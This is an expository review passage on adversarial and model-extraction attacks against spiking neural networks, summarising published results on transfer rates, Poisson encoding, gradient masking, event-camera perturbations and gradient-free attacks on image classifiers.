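In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) attacked ANNs and SNNs trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Both kinds of target have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The SNN uses Poisson encoding with ten timesteps. The attacker sees only the target's output labels, starts with ten images per class and can make 102,400 queries. The substitute is always an ANN with the same architecture as the ANN target.

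They compared four ways of making new queries:

- Papernot takes one step that raises the substitute's loss.
- N I-FGSM takes five smaller steps that raise the loss, within a bound of 8/255.
- T-RND I-FGSM takes 11 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class, within 64/255.
- COLOR randomly brightens or darkens each colour channel and uses no gradient.

The last three come from *PRADA* (2018), which describes a general procedure for copying a network through queries.

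Moshruba and Parsa then used each finished substitute to make adversarial examples from 1,000 test images, with an 11-step attack and a bound of 64/255. That is eight times the common bound, or four times on CIFAR-10, because they scale its pixel values to the range −1 to 1. An untargeted example transfers if it changes the target's label, and a targeted one only if the target returns the wrong class the attacker chose. The table gives transfer rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

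| Dataset | Query method | Untargeted, ANN | Untargeted, SNN | Targeted, ANN | Targeted, SNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Papernot | 52.7 | 24.5 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | N I-FGSM | 12.0 | 34.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| MNIST | T-RND I-FGSM | 71.2 | 69.4 | 50.3 | 15.4 |
| MNIST | COLOR | 25.2 | 34.6 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Papernot | 84.0 | 54.4 | 27.9 | 5.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | N I-FGSM | 73.3 | 54.0 | 24.3 | 9.1 |
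| Fashion-MNIST | T-RND I-FGSM | 85.5 | 77.9 | 53.7 | 21.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | COLOR | 63.5 | 51.4 | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Papernot | 43.7 | 30.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | N I-FGSM | 46.7 | 30.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | T-RND I-FGSM | 50.5 | 40.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | COLOR | 51.0 | 40.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

On average, targeted examples transferred to the SNNs 7.7% of the time and to the ANNs 17.0% of the time, a 54% lower rate for the SNNs. Untargeted examples also transferred less often to the SNNs, by more than two percentage points in nine of the 12 settings and by 9.7 points on average.

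The 54% depends heavily on two settings, T-RND I-FGSM on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which account for about three-fifths of the gap in targeted transfer. The SNN's rate is more than two points lower in only five of the 12 settings. The CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about targeted transfer because the substitutes copied neither target well, giving the same label as the target on only 23% to 38% of test images.

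### Random labels and output consistency

Poisson encoding draws new spikes for every query, so the SNN can give the same image different labels. This adds errors to the labels that the substitute learns from, and even a perfect copy of the SNN would sometimes disagree with it.

Moshruba and Parsa introduce output consistency to measure how much agreement is possible. If the target gives input x the label c with probability p_c(x), its output consistency is

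C = average over inputs of max_c p_c(x)

A substitute maximizes its expected agreement with a single query of the target by predicting the target's most common label for each input, so this agreement cannot exceed C. Suppose a target labels one image "3" in 90% of queries and "8" in the rest. It labels a second image "3" in 40% of queries, "5" in 35% and "8" in 25%. For these two images, C is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65, so a substitute that agrees with the target 39% of the time reaches 60% of the maximum.

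The SNN's output consistency on ordinary test images was 0.997 for MNIST, 0.959 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.809 for CIFAR-10. On random-pixel images it was 0.636, 0.839 and 0.547, respectively. On those images, substitutes agreed with the SNN 38% less often than with the ANN, but dividing the agreement rate by output consistency reduced the gap to 8%. This correction may be slightly too small, because Moshruba and Parsa estimate consistency from only 25 queries per input, which can overstate it. When two labels are equally likely, the more common one makes up about 58% of 25 queries on average, not 50%.

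Agreement on random pixels is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples. Moshruba and Parsa tested transfer more directly with an attacker who queries each input five times and keeps the most common label. If an input gets its usual label 80% of the time and one other label the rest of the time, the majority label from five queries is the usual one 94% of the time. The repeated queries count towards the query budget, so this attacker can label at most 20,480 different inputs.

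On MNIST with the Papernot method, majority voting raised targeted transfer to the SNN from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as the ANN's 11.4%. Untargeted transfer rose from 24.5% to 63.6%, above the ANN's 52.7%. In the final test the researchers still queried the SNN only once per image, so the gain came from cleaner training labels. This is good evidence that random labels caused the low transfer in that setting. But they tried majority voting only there, and not with T-RND I-FGSM, which has the largest gap in the table (50.3% against 15.4%).

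Random labels can also inflate untargeted transfer, because any label change counts as a success. With a consistency of 0.809, two queries of the same unaltered CIFAR-10 image give different labels at least 19% of the time on average. A large part of the SNN's 30% to 41% untargeted transfer on CIFAR-10 might therefore have occurred without any perturbation.

Substitutes agreed less with the SNN than with the ANN on MNIST, but not on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and this gap remains unexplained. With the Papernot method, substitutes matched the ANN's label on 96.1% of MNIST test digits and the SNN's on 90.3%, although the SNN's consistency on MNIST is 99.7%. Majority voting left agreement with the SNN at 90.2%, and more queries did not help either. In separate runs, agreement with the SNN peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries, while the ANN's substitute had reached 89.8% after 800.

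### Limits of the comparison

The networks are small, and only the last two layers of the target SNN contain spiking neurons. Its convolutional layers use ReLU, a standard continuous activation. The results may not hold for deep networks that spike throughout. The study also lacks a control that uses the same SNN with direct encoding, which would have shown the effect of the spiking neurons without random labels.

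The substitute also has the same architecture as the ANN target, which may make the ANN easier to copy. Papernot and colleagues found that the choice of architecture had a limited effect on transfer, but *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes it as fundamental to whether copying succeeds.

The SNN and the ANNs also handle negative pixel values differently, and the attacker's queries can contain such values on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The SNN's encoder turns them into zeros, while the ANNs process them unchanged. Darkening a black background therefore has no effect on the SNN. Moshruba and Parsa think this mismatch explains part of COLOR's poor agreement on random images. It can't be the main reason attacks made with the Papernot method transferred poorly on MNIST, because majority voting restored transfer without a change of encoder.

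An earlier study, *Do Spikes Protect Privacy?* (Poursiami, Moshruba and Parsa, 2025), found almost the reverse pattern in agreement. It trained substitutes with 1.28 million queries to reconstruct training images. Agreement on random inputs, scored as 1 minus the mean error in the output values, was higher for the substitute of a Poisson-encoded SNN than for that of an ANN (0.954 against 0.893 on MNIST). Yet the SNN's substitute classified only 19.88% of test digits correctly, compared with 68.13% for the ANN's. The score is lenient because, with ten classes, two networks that were always certain of different digits would still score 0.8. The two studies' agreement figures are therefore not comparable.

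### Poisson encoding and leak

Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, had already linked robustness to Poisson encoding. They made adversarial examples on a separately trained ANN, without querying the target. On a five-layer VGG (VGG-5) trained on CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 left an ANN with 9.3% accuracy, a converted SNN with 9.6%, and an SNN trained further with surrogate gradients after conversion with 16.0%. A second comparison in the paper, which also uses a separately trained VGG-5 as the source, gives 4.7%, 11.6% and 9.7%, in the same order. The further-trained SNN beats the ANN in both comparisons but beats the converted SNN only in the first.

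The converted networks run for many more timesteps, which averages out the encoder's randomness. For a pixel of brightness x, the share of timesteps with a spike has a standard deviation of √(x(1 − x)/T) over T timesteps. At x = 0.5, this is 0.158 for the ten timesteps that Moshruba and Parsa use, 0.071 for 50 and 0.011 for 2,000. Comparing these values with the perturbation of 0.031 exaggerates the protection that randomness gives, because random changes partly cancel when a neuron sums many pixels, while adversarial changes add up.

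The measurements fit this account. Reducing the number of timesteps from 150 to 50 raised the further-trained SNN's accuracy under transferred FGSM by about 5 points. For the converted SNN, varying the number between 300 and 2,000 made little difference. Sharmin and colleagues attribute the effect to the encoder's coarse rounding of the input rather than to its randomness, but both the rounding error and the randomness shrink as timesteps increase.

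Increasing leak by lowering the leak factor to 0.95 also raised accuracy under transferred FGSM and PGD attacks, by 3 to 6 points. Sharmin and colleagues attribute this to leak making neurons fire less often. By their formula, a neuron whose threshold is ten times its constant input fires about every 10.5 timesteps at a leak factor of 0.99 and every 13.5 at 0.95.

*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* compares encodings on the same architecture. The adversarial examples come from a separately trained SNN with direct encoding. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after a transferred 50-step PGD attack at 8/255.

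| Network and dataset | Direct encoding | Partly random encoding | Poisson encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.85 → 7.38 | 87.36 → 62.65 | 81.67 → 62.89 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.05 → 0.03 | 88.95 → 72.98 | 83.20 → 71.53 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 73.44 → 0.42 | 67.82 → 43.83 | 54.07 → 39.53 |

The partly random encoding is the paper's own method. On CIFAR-10 it randomly rounds each pixel up or down to 0, 0.5 or 1 at every timestep. It adds an average variance of about 0.02 per pixel in one example image, compared with 0.19 for Poisson encoding, but gives about the same protection. The amount of noise therefore can't fully explain the protection. The source network also uses direct encoding, which probably makes transfer to the direct-encoded target easier.

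### Averaging gradients over random draws

In a white-box attack, Poisson encoding makes the gradient random as well. Sharmin and colleagues get a gradient through the encoder by treating the average of the spikes as the image itself, but each draw of spikes still gives a different result. The remedy, known as expectation over transformation, is to average over K draws:

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(f(x, rₖ), y)

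Here f is the network and rₖ is a fresh set of random numbers for the encoder. Averaging K draws reduces the standard deviation of the estimate by a factor of √K. Suppose a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. One draw gives the right sign 69% of the time, and the average of 16 draws does so 98% of the time. As with majority voting, greater accuracy requires more repetition, here K forward and backward passes per step.

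Without averaging, Poisson encoding can look more protective than it is. *Rate Coding or Direct Coding* (2022) found that Poisson-encoded SNNs were up to about 20% more accurate under attack than direct-encoded ones. The paper attributes this to the attacker having to approximate the encoder's gradient, which amounts to gradient masking.

In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of averaging on SNNs that add Gaussian noise to the image, a method they argue is conceptually equivalent to Poisson encoding. On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered accuracy under PGD from 37.28% to 28.72% with weak noise and from 58.94% to 48.93% with strong noise. Ordinary PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 8.5% of test images in each case. The networks kept much of their accuracy, so the attack with averaging did not remove all of the apparent protection.

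In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Poisson encoding protected a network less than adversarial training did. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD at 4/255 lowered the accuracy of a Poisson-encoded SNN from 57.33% to 11.88%. With direct encoding, accuracy fell from 59.62% to 0.05% for an undefended SNN and from 58.36% to 19.67% for an adversarially trained one.

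Random encoding also interferes with Auto-PGD, which compares the loss at different points to decide which to keep. On an adversarially trained VGG-11 with direct encoding, *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding* reports 17.18% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 14.60% under ten-step Auto-PGD. With the paper's partly random encoding, Auto-PGD becomes the weaker attack, with accuracy at 24.94% under PGD and 34.37% under Auto-PGD. A likely reason is that Auto-PGD sometimes keeps a point only because the random encoding happened to produce a high loss there. Averaging the loss as well as the gradient over several encodings should reduce this problem.

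### Spiking substitutes

No one appears to have published a study that trains an SNN as a substitute by querying the target and then makes adversarial examples on the substitute. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) came closest in *MeMark*, a paper on marking SNNs so that their owners can identify copies. They trained a new SNN on the outputs of an existing one, and after 1,500 steps its loss on the original task was 2.447, compared with 2.442 for the original. This suggests that one SNN can learn another's task from its outputs, but they did not test whether adversarial examples transfer between the two.

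A spiking substitute might reproduce the target's jumps better than an ANN does, but the attacker would then need a surrogate gradient to attack the substitute. Sharmin and colleagues' results for separately trained networks suggest that this drawback could outweigh the benefit. FGSM examples made on an ANN left their further-trained SNN with 21.5% accuracy, while examples made on a second SNN of the same kind left it with 32.9%. With PGD, the figures were 9.7% and 17.0%. Those attacks predate the adaptive surrogate gradients developed since 2022, which might make a spiking substitute more useful.

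## Attacks on event-camera data

Event cameras, or dynamic vision sensors, give an attacker another problem besides the missing gradient, because the input itself consists of spikes. Each pixel independently reports only changes in brightness, as events with a time, a location and a polarity (brighter or darker). Designers usually divide a recording into time bins and turn each bin into a frame with one channel per polarity. An integer frame holds the number of events at each location. Most neuromorphic chips require binary frames, which hold a 1 where there was at least one event and a 0 elsewhere.

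The smallest possible change to a binary frame is to add or delete a whole event. The usual perturbation of 8/255 would turn a 0 into 0.031, which the chip can't accept, and rounding would turn it back into a 0. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which studies attacks that increase a network's energy use, notes that the perturbation bound then becomes a limit on how many values can be flipped, and that forcing a continuous perturbation back to binary values destroys the gradient signal.

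Attackers can still run PGD on integer frames by treating the counts as continuous. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun and colleagues did this on CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the attack success rate was 45.9% with the training surrogate and between 37.3% and 45.8% with RGA, HART and PDSG, the backward functions described earlier. The attack can produce fractional event counts, such as 2.03, which a camera can't record, so these inputs aren't realistic either.

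A gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of flipping a pixel, because it describes an infinitely small change. Suppose output neurons fire at a threshold of 1, and the correct class's neuron has a potential of 1.2 while a rival's has 0.5. Turning on pixel A would raise the rival's potential by 0.6, and turning on pixel B would lower the correct neuron's by 0.15. Flipping A therefore makes the rival fire and removes the correct class's lead, while flipping B leaves the correct neuron at 1.05, still firing. With a rectangular surrogate of half-width 0.25, however, the gradient of the lead is 0 for A and −0.3 for B, which ranks B first. With half-width 1, the gradients are −0.3 and −0.075, which ranks A first.

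### Turning gradients into flips

At every iteration, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, scale the sizes of the gradients to between 0 and 1 and use them as the probabilities of selecting each input value. The sign of the gradient determines whether to add or delete an event, and the attack ignores impossible changes, such as deleting an event that isn't there. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits recorded with an event camera, the random selection removed more than 96% of the nonzero gradient entries.

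This fails if every gradient is zero. With a rectangular surrogate of half-width 0.25, the first gradient was zero everywhere for 130 of 500 N-MNIST inputs and 41 of 500 CIFAR10-DVS inputs. When this happens, the attack flips values at random and tries again. At the recommended rate of 5%, one random step flips about 1,700 of the 34,680 values in an N-MNIST input.

The attack succeeded on 97.4% of N-MNIST inputs and all CIFAR10-DVS inputs when the networks were trained with a squared-error loss. With a cross-entropy loss, 256 of the 500 N-MNIST inputs started with an all-zero gradient, and success at forcing a chosen wrong class fell from 99.4% to 16.8%. Liang and colleagues found that it often helped to raise the firing threshold in the second-to-last layer while generating the adversarial examples, which they then tested on the unmodified network.

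Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, adapted SparseFool, an ANN attack that approximates the decision boundary as flat, finds the nearest point on it and concentrates the required change in a few pixels. Their version, SpikeFool, rounds the result to whole events at each iteration. It also sets a minimum step size, because close to the boundary the calculated step becomes too small to push any neuron's potential across its threshold. Without the minimum, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST samples.

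Büchel and colleagues also confirmed that their attacks work on a neuromorphic chip, the Speck2b. They generated the examples in a simulation that runs in timesteps, whereas the chip processes events as they arrive. For simplicity they sent the chip only the added events, which outnumbered the deleted ones by 28 to one on N-MNIST.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, instead learn which input values to flip. Their attack gives each value an adjustable score, converts the score into a probability, and flips the value if the probability exceeds 0.5. In the backward pass, the attack treats this cutoff as if it passed its input through unchanged, so it relies on an assumed gradient at the input as well as in the spiking layers.

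This attack succeeded on every input tested. On DVS-Gesture, a set of recorded hand and arm gestures, it needed about 855 flips compared with 309 for SpikeFool, calculated from the percentages and input sizes that Raptis and Stratigopoulos report. Their attack changes a smaller percentage of the input, 0.0018% compared with 0.0065%, because they divide each recording into ten times as many timesteps as they attribute to the SpikeFool test. On N-MNIST, their attack needed fewer flips, about 212 compared with 256 to 272. The attacks were also tested on different networks, so neither comparison shows which attack is better.

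### Measuring what a flip does

An attacker who has the network can flip a value, run the forward pass and see what happens to the loss. Testing every value this way would take too long, since a CIFAR10-DVS input with ten frames has 327,680 of them. The sparse dynamic attack by Lun and colleagues therefore uses gradients to make a shortlist and measured differences to choose from it. The loss is the correct class's lead over the strongest rival, with a minimum of zero. Each iteration goes as follows:

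1. Calculate the gradient and discard values for which it predicts that a flip would raise the loss.
2. Shortlist the values with the largest gradients, ten in the first iteration and ten more in each later one.
3. Flip each shortlisted value on its own and measure the loss.
4. Keep every flip that did not raise the loss, and apply them all together.

The measurement for value i is

FDᵢ = (L(x + Δxᵢ · eᵢ) − L(x)) / Δxᵢ

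where Δxᵢ is +1 for adding an event and −1 for deleting one, and eᵢ selects that value alone. Once the network misclassifies the input, the attack sorts the flips by the size of their measured effect and uses a binary search to undo as many of the weakest as it can.

The measurement needs only forward passes, so it doesn't depend on the surrogate. In the example with pixels A and B, the measured changes in the lead are −1 and 0 whichever surrogate the attacker uses. But the choice of surrogate affects which pixels are shortlisted for measurement. If the shortlist holds only one pixel, an attacker using the narrow surrogate tests B and never tests A. If it holds two, the attacker finds A with either surrogate. Letting the shortlist grow is therefore important. When Lun and colleagues fixed it at ten values, the attack succeeded on only 12% of CIFAR10-DVS inputs, compared with 100% when it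 grew.

The table gives success rates in percent when the attacker may change fewer than 800 input values. Each figure comes from 100 inputs.

| Dataset | Attack | Training surrogate | RGA | HART | PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool | 93 | 20 | 46 | 27 |
| N-MNIST | Sparse dynamic attack | 93 | 86 | 92 | 99 |
| DVS-Gesture | SpikeFool | 16 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| DVS-Gesture | Sparse dynamic attack | 38 | 39 | 40 | 52 |
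| CIFAR10-DVS | SpikeFool | 70 | 13 | 33 | 8 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Sparse dynamic attack | 78 | 34 | 57 | 82 |

On N-MNIST, SpikeFool falls from 93% with the training surrogate to 27% with PDSG, while the sparse dynamic attack stays between 86% and 99%. SpikeFool may be more sensitive because it uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, so errors in both the gradient's size and its direction matter. The attack by Liang and colleagues never exceeds 34% in this test because it usually needs more than 800 changes.

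Measured differences reduce the dependence on the surrogate but don't remove it. On CIFAR10-DVS, the sparse dynamic attack's success rate still ranges from 34% with RGA to 82% with PDSG. The surrogate matters less on N-MNIST, where an input has only 23,120 values and a poor shortlist is more likely to include useful ones. But when the attack is limited to 200 changes, success there again varies widely, from 9% with RGA to 23% with the training surrogate and 63% with PDSG.

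Each cell covers 100 inputs, so small gaps may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 82% on CIFAR10-DVS runs from about 73% to 88%, so the true success rate with the training surrogate, measured at 78%, could easily be as high. The same uncertainty applies to the test in which Lun and colleagues added the attack's components one at a time on that dataset. Gradients alone succeeded on 69% of inputs. The new loss raised this to 72%, measured differences to 75%, undoing weak flips to 78% and PDSG to 82%. They added the measured differences while using the training surrogate, so the test doesn't show how much these help when the gradient is poor.

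Success also depends on how many frames the recording is divided into. On CIFAR10-DVS, the sparse dynamic attack with fewer than 800 changes succeeded on 100% of inputs with five frames, 82% with ten and 13% with 20. The same number of changes is a smaller share of the input when there are more frames. Reducing the neurons' leak raised the success rate from 67% at a leak factor of 0.25 to 99% without leak.

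### Moving events in time

An attacker can also alter only the timing of events. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, move events to other time bins while keeping each at its original pixel and polarity. On a binary frame, two events at the same pixel and polarity can't share a bin. On an integer frame, the attack moves all the events in a bin together as one packet. The limit can be on how many bins each event moves, the total number of bins moved across all events, or how many events move.

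The attack learns a probability for every possible move of an event. In the forward pass, it places whole events in order of probability, skipping occupied bins, until it reaches the limit. In the backward pass, it spreads each event over several bins, so an event with a 70% chance of staying and a 30% chance of moving one bin later counts as 0.7 of an event in its original bin and 0.3 in the next. In one test, success fell from 98.5% to 84.3% when the forward pass also used these fractional events, so it helps to evaluate the loss on legal inputs.

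With ten bins, moving events by at most one bin fooled a VGG-style spiking network on 96.4% of binary DVS-Gesture inputs and 65.9% of integer ones. Yu and colleagues compare such shifts to the timing noise of real sensors, but that noise would rarely move an event by a whole bin, though it could push one across a nearby bin boundary. An N-MNIST recording lasts 300 milliseconds, so each of its ten bins averages 30 milliseconds, while event cameras record times to the microsecond. Finer bins weaken the attack on binary frames. When events were moved by a total of 8,000 bins, the success rate fell from 98.5% with ten bins to 29.1% with 40.

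Yu and colleagues compared retiming with SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack on binary frames. Moving an event changes two values, because one bin empties and another fills, so retiming 2,000 events changes 4,000 values. On the VGG-style network, retiming 2,000 events succeeded on 87.2% of DVS-Gesture inputs. The sparse dynamic attack reached about the same rate, 85.0%, with 4,000 changed values. With 2,000, it reached 67.1% and SpikeFool 18.9%. On a spiking ResNet-18, the sparse dynamic attack reached 91.2% with 4,000 changed values, while retiming 2,000 events reached 67.9%.

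Their rerun of the sparse dynamic attack also did worse than the original on CIFAR10-DVS, succeeding on 62% of inputs with 1,000 changes, compared with 82% with fewer than 800. Both groups attacked a ResNet-18 that used ten frames and had about 78% accuracy. The choice of 100 inputs alone can't explain such a large gap.

### Transfer between spiking networks

Yu and colleagues also made retimed examples on the VGG-style network and tested them on two other SNNs trained on DVS-Gesture: a ResNet-18 and a SpikingResformer, which combines a ResNet with a transformer. The table gives success rates in percent. "Source" is the network used to make the examples.

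| Permitted change | Frames | Source | ResNet-18 | SpikingResformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each event by up to 1 bin | Binary | 96.4 | 75.9 | 47.0 |
| Each event by up to 1 bin | Integer | 65.9 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Each event by up to 3 bins | Binary | 100 | 86.5 | 61.6 |
| Each event by up to 3 bins | Integer | 85.0 | 45.0 | 34.4 |
| 8,000 bins in total | Binary | 98.5 | 66.0 | 45.9 |
| 8,000 bins in total | Integer | 55.0 | 25.6 | 19.0 |
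| 4,000 moves | Binary | 98.9 | 81.0 | 55.4 |
| 4,000 moves | Integer | 67.4 | 43.2 | 16.4 |

The examples transfer less often on integer frames, partly because they fool the source less often. But they also transfer less often when success rates on the source are similar. With 8,000 moves, the integer attack fools the source on 95.9% of inputs, nearly as many as the binary attack with 4,000 moves, but it fools the ResNet-18 on only 65.9% and the SpikingResformer on only 31.5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that integer frames make a network respond more smoothly to timing changes, so a successful attack has to fit its source more closely.

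When the attacker works on the SpikingResformer directly, moving 4,000 events succeeds on 99.2% of binary inputs, compared with 55.4% for examples transferred from the VGG-style network. A transfer test alone would therefore greatly understate how vulnerable it is. For static images, Liang and colleagues give 12% as the upper limit on how often adversarial examples made on an ANN fool an SNN. The binary transfer rates in the table are far higher, but Yu and colleagues used a spiking source and a different kind of perturbation. All their transferred examples came from a single source network, which they trained on the dataset itself rather than on a target's answers to queries.

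## Whether low attack success shows a robust network

If an attack succeeds on 20% of images, at least 20% of them have adversarial examples. The other 80% may have none within the bound, or gradient masking may have kept the attack from finding them. Masking is evident when one surrogate fails and another succeeds on the same network, as happened with HIRE. When every surrogate tried so far has failed, it is harder to tell masking from robustness.

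### Gradient masking and its warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences for ANNs and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. They traced masking to operations without a useful derivative, to randomness, and to long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. An SNN with Poisson encoding can have all three.

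When an operation f has no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues find a smooth function g with similar outputs. The attacker runs f in the forward pass and uses the derivative of g in the backward pass. In an SNN, f is the spike function and g is the integral of the surrogate, so every attack surrogate is an instance of this method. They warn that each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

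The simplest surrogate is g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. It suits operations that barely change their input, such as image compression, but a spike is very different from the potential that caused it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* tested this surrogate with FGSM at 8/255 on an SNN with 90% of its connections removed. Accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.8%. It fell to 54.8% with the surrogate used in training, and to 50.4% with the most effective of 19 surrogates. When an image counted as misclassified if any of the 19 attacks succeeded on it, accuracy was 41.1%. Different surrogates evidently succeed on different images, and even the most effective one missed many images on which another succeeded.

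Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking. The table applies them to the ResNet-18 that Lun and colleagues hardened with adversarial training, using figures from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*. The white-box attacks use the same surrogate gradient as training and a bound of 2/255 unless otherwise stated.

| Warning sign | Hardened ResNet-18 |
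|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | No: FGSM 4.10%, PGD 4.21% |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | Yes: Square Attack 44.79%, PGD 4.21% |
| A larger bound does not raise success | No: PGD rises to 28.23% at 8/255 |
| Attacks without a bound fall short of 100% | Not reported |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | Not reported |

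The comparison with a black-box attack reveals a problem with this network that an evaluator would have missed by comparing only FGSM with PGD and small bounds with large ones.

In an ANN, these signs point to a fault in the network's own gradient, but in an SNN they can also come from the attacker's choice of surrogate. RGA showed the first sign on Lun and colleagues' ImageNet transformer, yet an attack using the training surrogate worked well on the same network. Masking in an SNN therefore depends on both the network and the surrogate.

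### Attacks that use no gradient

The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a random search. At each step it picks a square region of the image, shifts each colour channel there up or down by the maximum allowed amount, and runs the network. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The attack needs the network's output scores but no backward pass, so a poor surrogate gradient can't affect it. RayS needs only the predicted label.

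Lun and colleagues compared both with PGD. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Network | Bound | PGD, training surrogate | PGD, PDSG | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4.21 | 10.68 | 44.79 | 18.10 |
| Hardened ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.23 | 62.16 | 56.54 | 33.30 |
| Undefended ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.74 | 69.62 | 29.79 | 13.40 |
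| Undefended ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.81 | 100.00 | 66.10 | 52.96 |
| Undefended VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 41.07 | 39.20 | 26.86 | 12.81 |
| Undefended VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98.35 | 99.71 | 57.42 | 56.92 |
| Undefended ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 81.92 | 78.50 | 50.67 | 32.64 |
| Undefended ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 78.80 | 71.80 |

On the undefended networks, PGD with either surrogate beats both gradient-free attacks at both bounds. The surrogate gradients of these networks are good enough for PGD to outperform a random search by a wide margin.

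On the hardened network at 2/255, by contrast, PGD with PDSG missed adversarial examples for at least 34% of the images, and PGD with the training surrogate missed them for at least 40%. Even Auto-PGD with PDSG, the strongest gradient attack in the paper, reached a success rate of only 21.56%. At 8/255, PDSG overtakes the Square Attack, but the training surrogate still does worse than the Square Attack, even with Auto-PGD.

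A likely explanation is that the network was trained against PGD at this same bound. A network can do well in such training by classifying perturbed images correctly, but also by making PGD produce harmless perturbations. Wang and colleagues raise a related concern about adversarial training for SNNs in general. It typically uses five to ten PGD steps with the training surrogate, and they argue that examples this weak severely compromise the training.

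The hardening appears to help against gradient attacks but to hurt against the Square Attack. At 2/255, PGD with the training surrogate leaves the undefended ResNet-18 with 31.5% accuracy and the hardened one with 86.8%. The Square Attack leaves them with 66.5% and 50.0%, respectively. RayS is also slightly more effective against the hardened network.

The fairest comparison uses the strongest attack on each network. Auto-PGD with PDSG succeeded 75.18% of the time on the undefended network, and the Square Attack succeeded 44.79% of the time on the hardened one. By that measure, the training made the network more robust, though by far less than the PGD results suggest. The hardened network's figure is less certain because the Square Attack is a random search, and Lun and colleagues don't say how many queries it made. More queries might have raised the figure.

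### False robustness in parallel spiking neurons

A gradient-free attack isn't always necessary to expose masking, because a better surrogate can do it too.

The clearest case comes from Wang and colleagues' tests on the parallel spiking neuron, which calculates its potentials for all timesteps at once by multiplying the input sequence by a learned matrix. It has no reset and learns a separate threshold for each timestep. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network of these neurons at 8/255 and attacked it at the same bound. With their SA-PGD search, attacks using the training surrogate succeeded on 78.62% of images, and attacks using ASSG succeeded on 98.56%. The network's accuracy under attack was 16.5% with the training surrogate and 1.1% with ASSG.

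They hardened a network of leaky neurons in the same way. It kept 19.6% accuracy when attacked using the training surrogate, which made it look about as robust as the network of parallel neurons. Under ASSG it kept 9.1%, about eight times as much as the parallel network. Tests with the training surrogate alone would therefore have given little reason to prefer the leaky neurons.

The surrogate's shape can't explain the jump, because Wang and colleagues trained the parallel neurons with an arctangent of sharpness 4, and ASSG also uses an arctangent by default. The two differ only in sharpness. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a single well-chosen sharpness would have worked as well as a separate one for each neuron.

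A better search would not have revealed the problem either. With the training surrogate, Auto-PGD succeeded on 78.49% of images and SA-PGD on 78.62%. Researchers often run more iterations and, if the success rate levels off, conclude that the attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* makes this check with its ensemble of surrogates on an SNN that lacks 30% of its connections. Accuracy fell from 28.9% with seven PGD steps to 27.9% with ten, 26.2% with 20 and 25.4% with 40. A working attack behaves this way, but Wang and colleagues' results show that an attack can also level off at a success rate well below what a better surrogate achieves.

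### The evidence for real robustness

The same paper on sparse connectivity has the best evidence that an SNN can withstand attacks that don't depend on its gradient. It converts a hardened ANN into an SNN and runs the Square Attack identically on both. The table gives accuracy in percent for VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, each with 90% of its connections removed, at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

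| Attack | Converted SNN | ANN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 52.3 | 61.1 |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 46.5 | 51.6 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 36.3 | 32.7 |
| PGD, ten steps | 26.1 | 22.2 |
| Auto-PGD | 21.1 | 19.3 |

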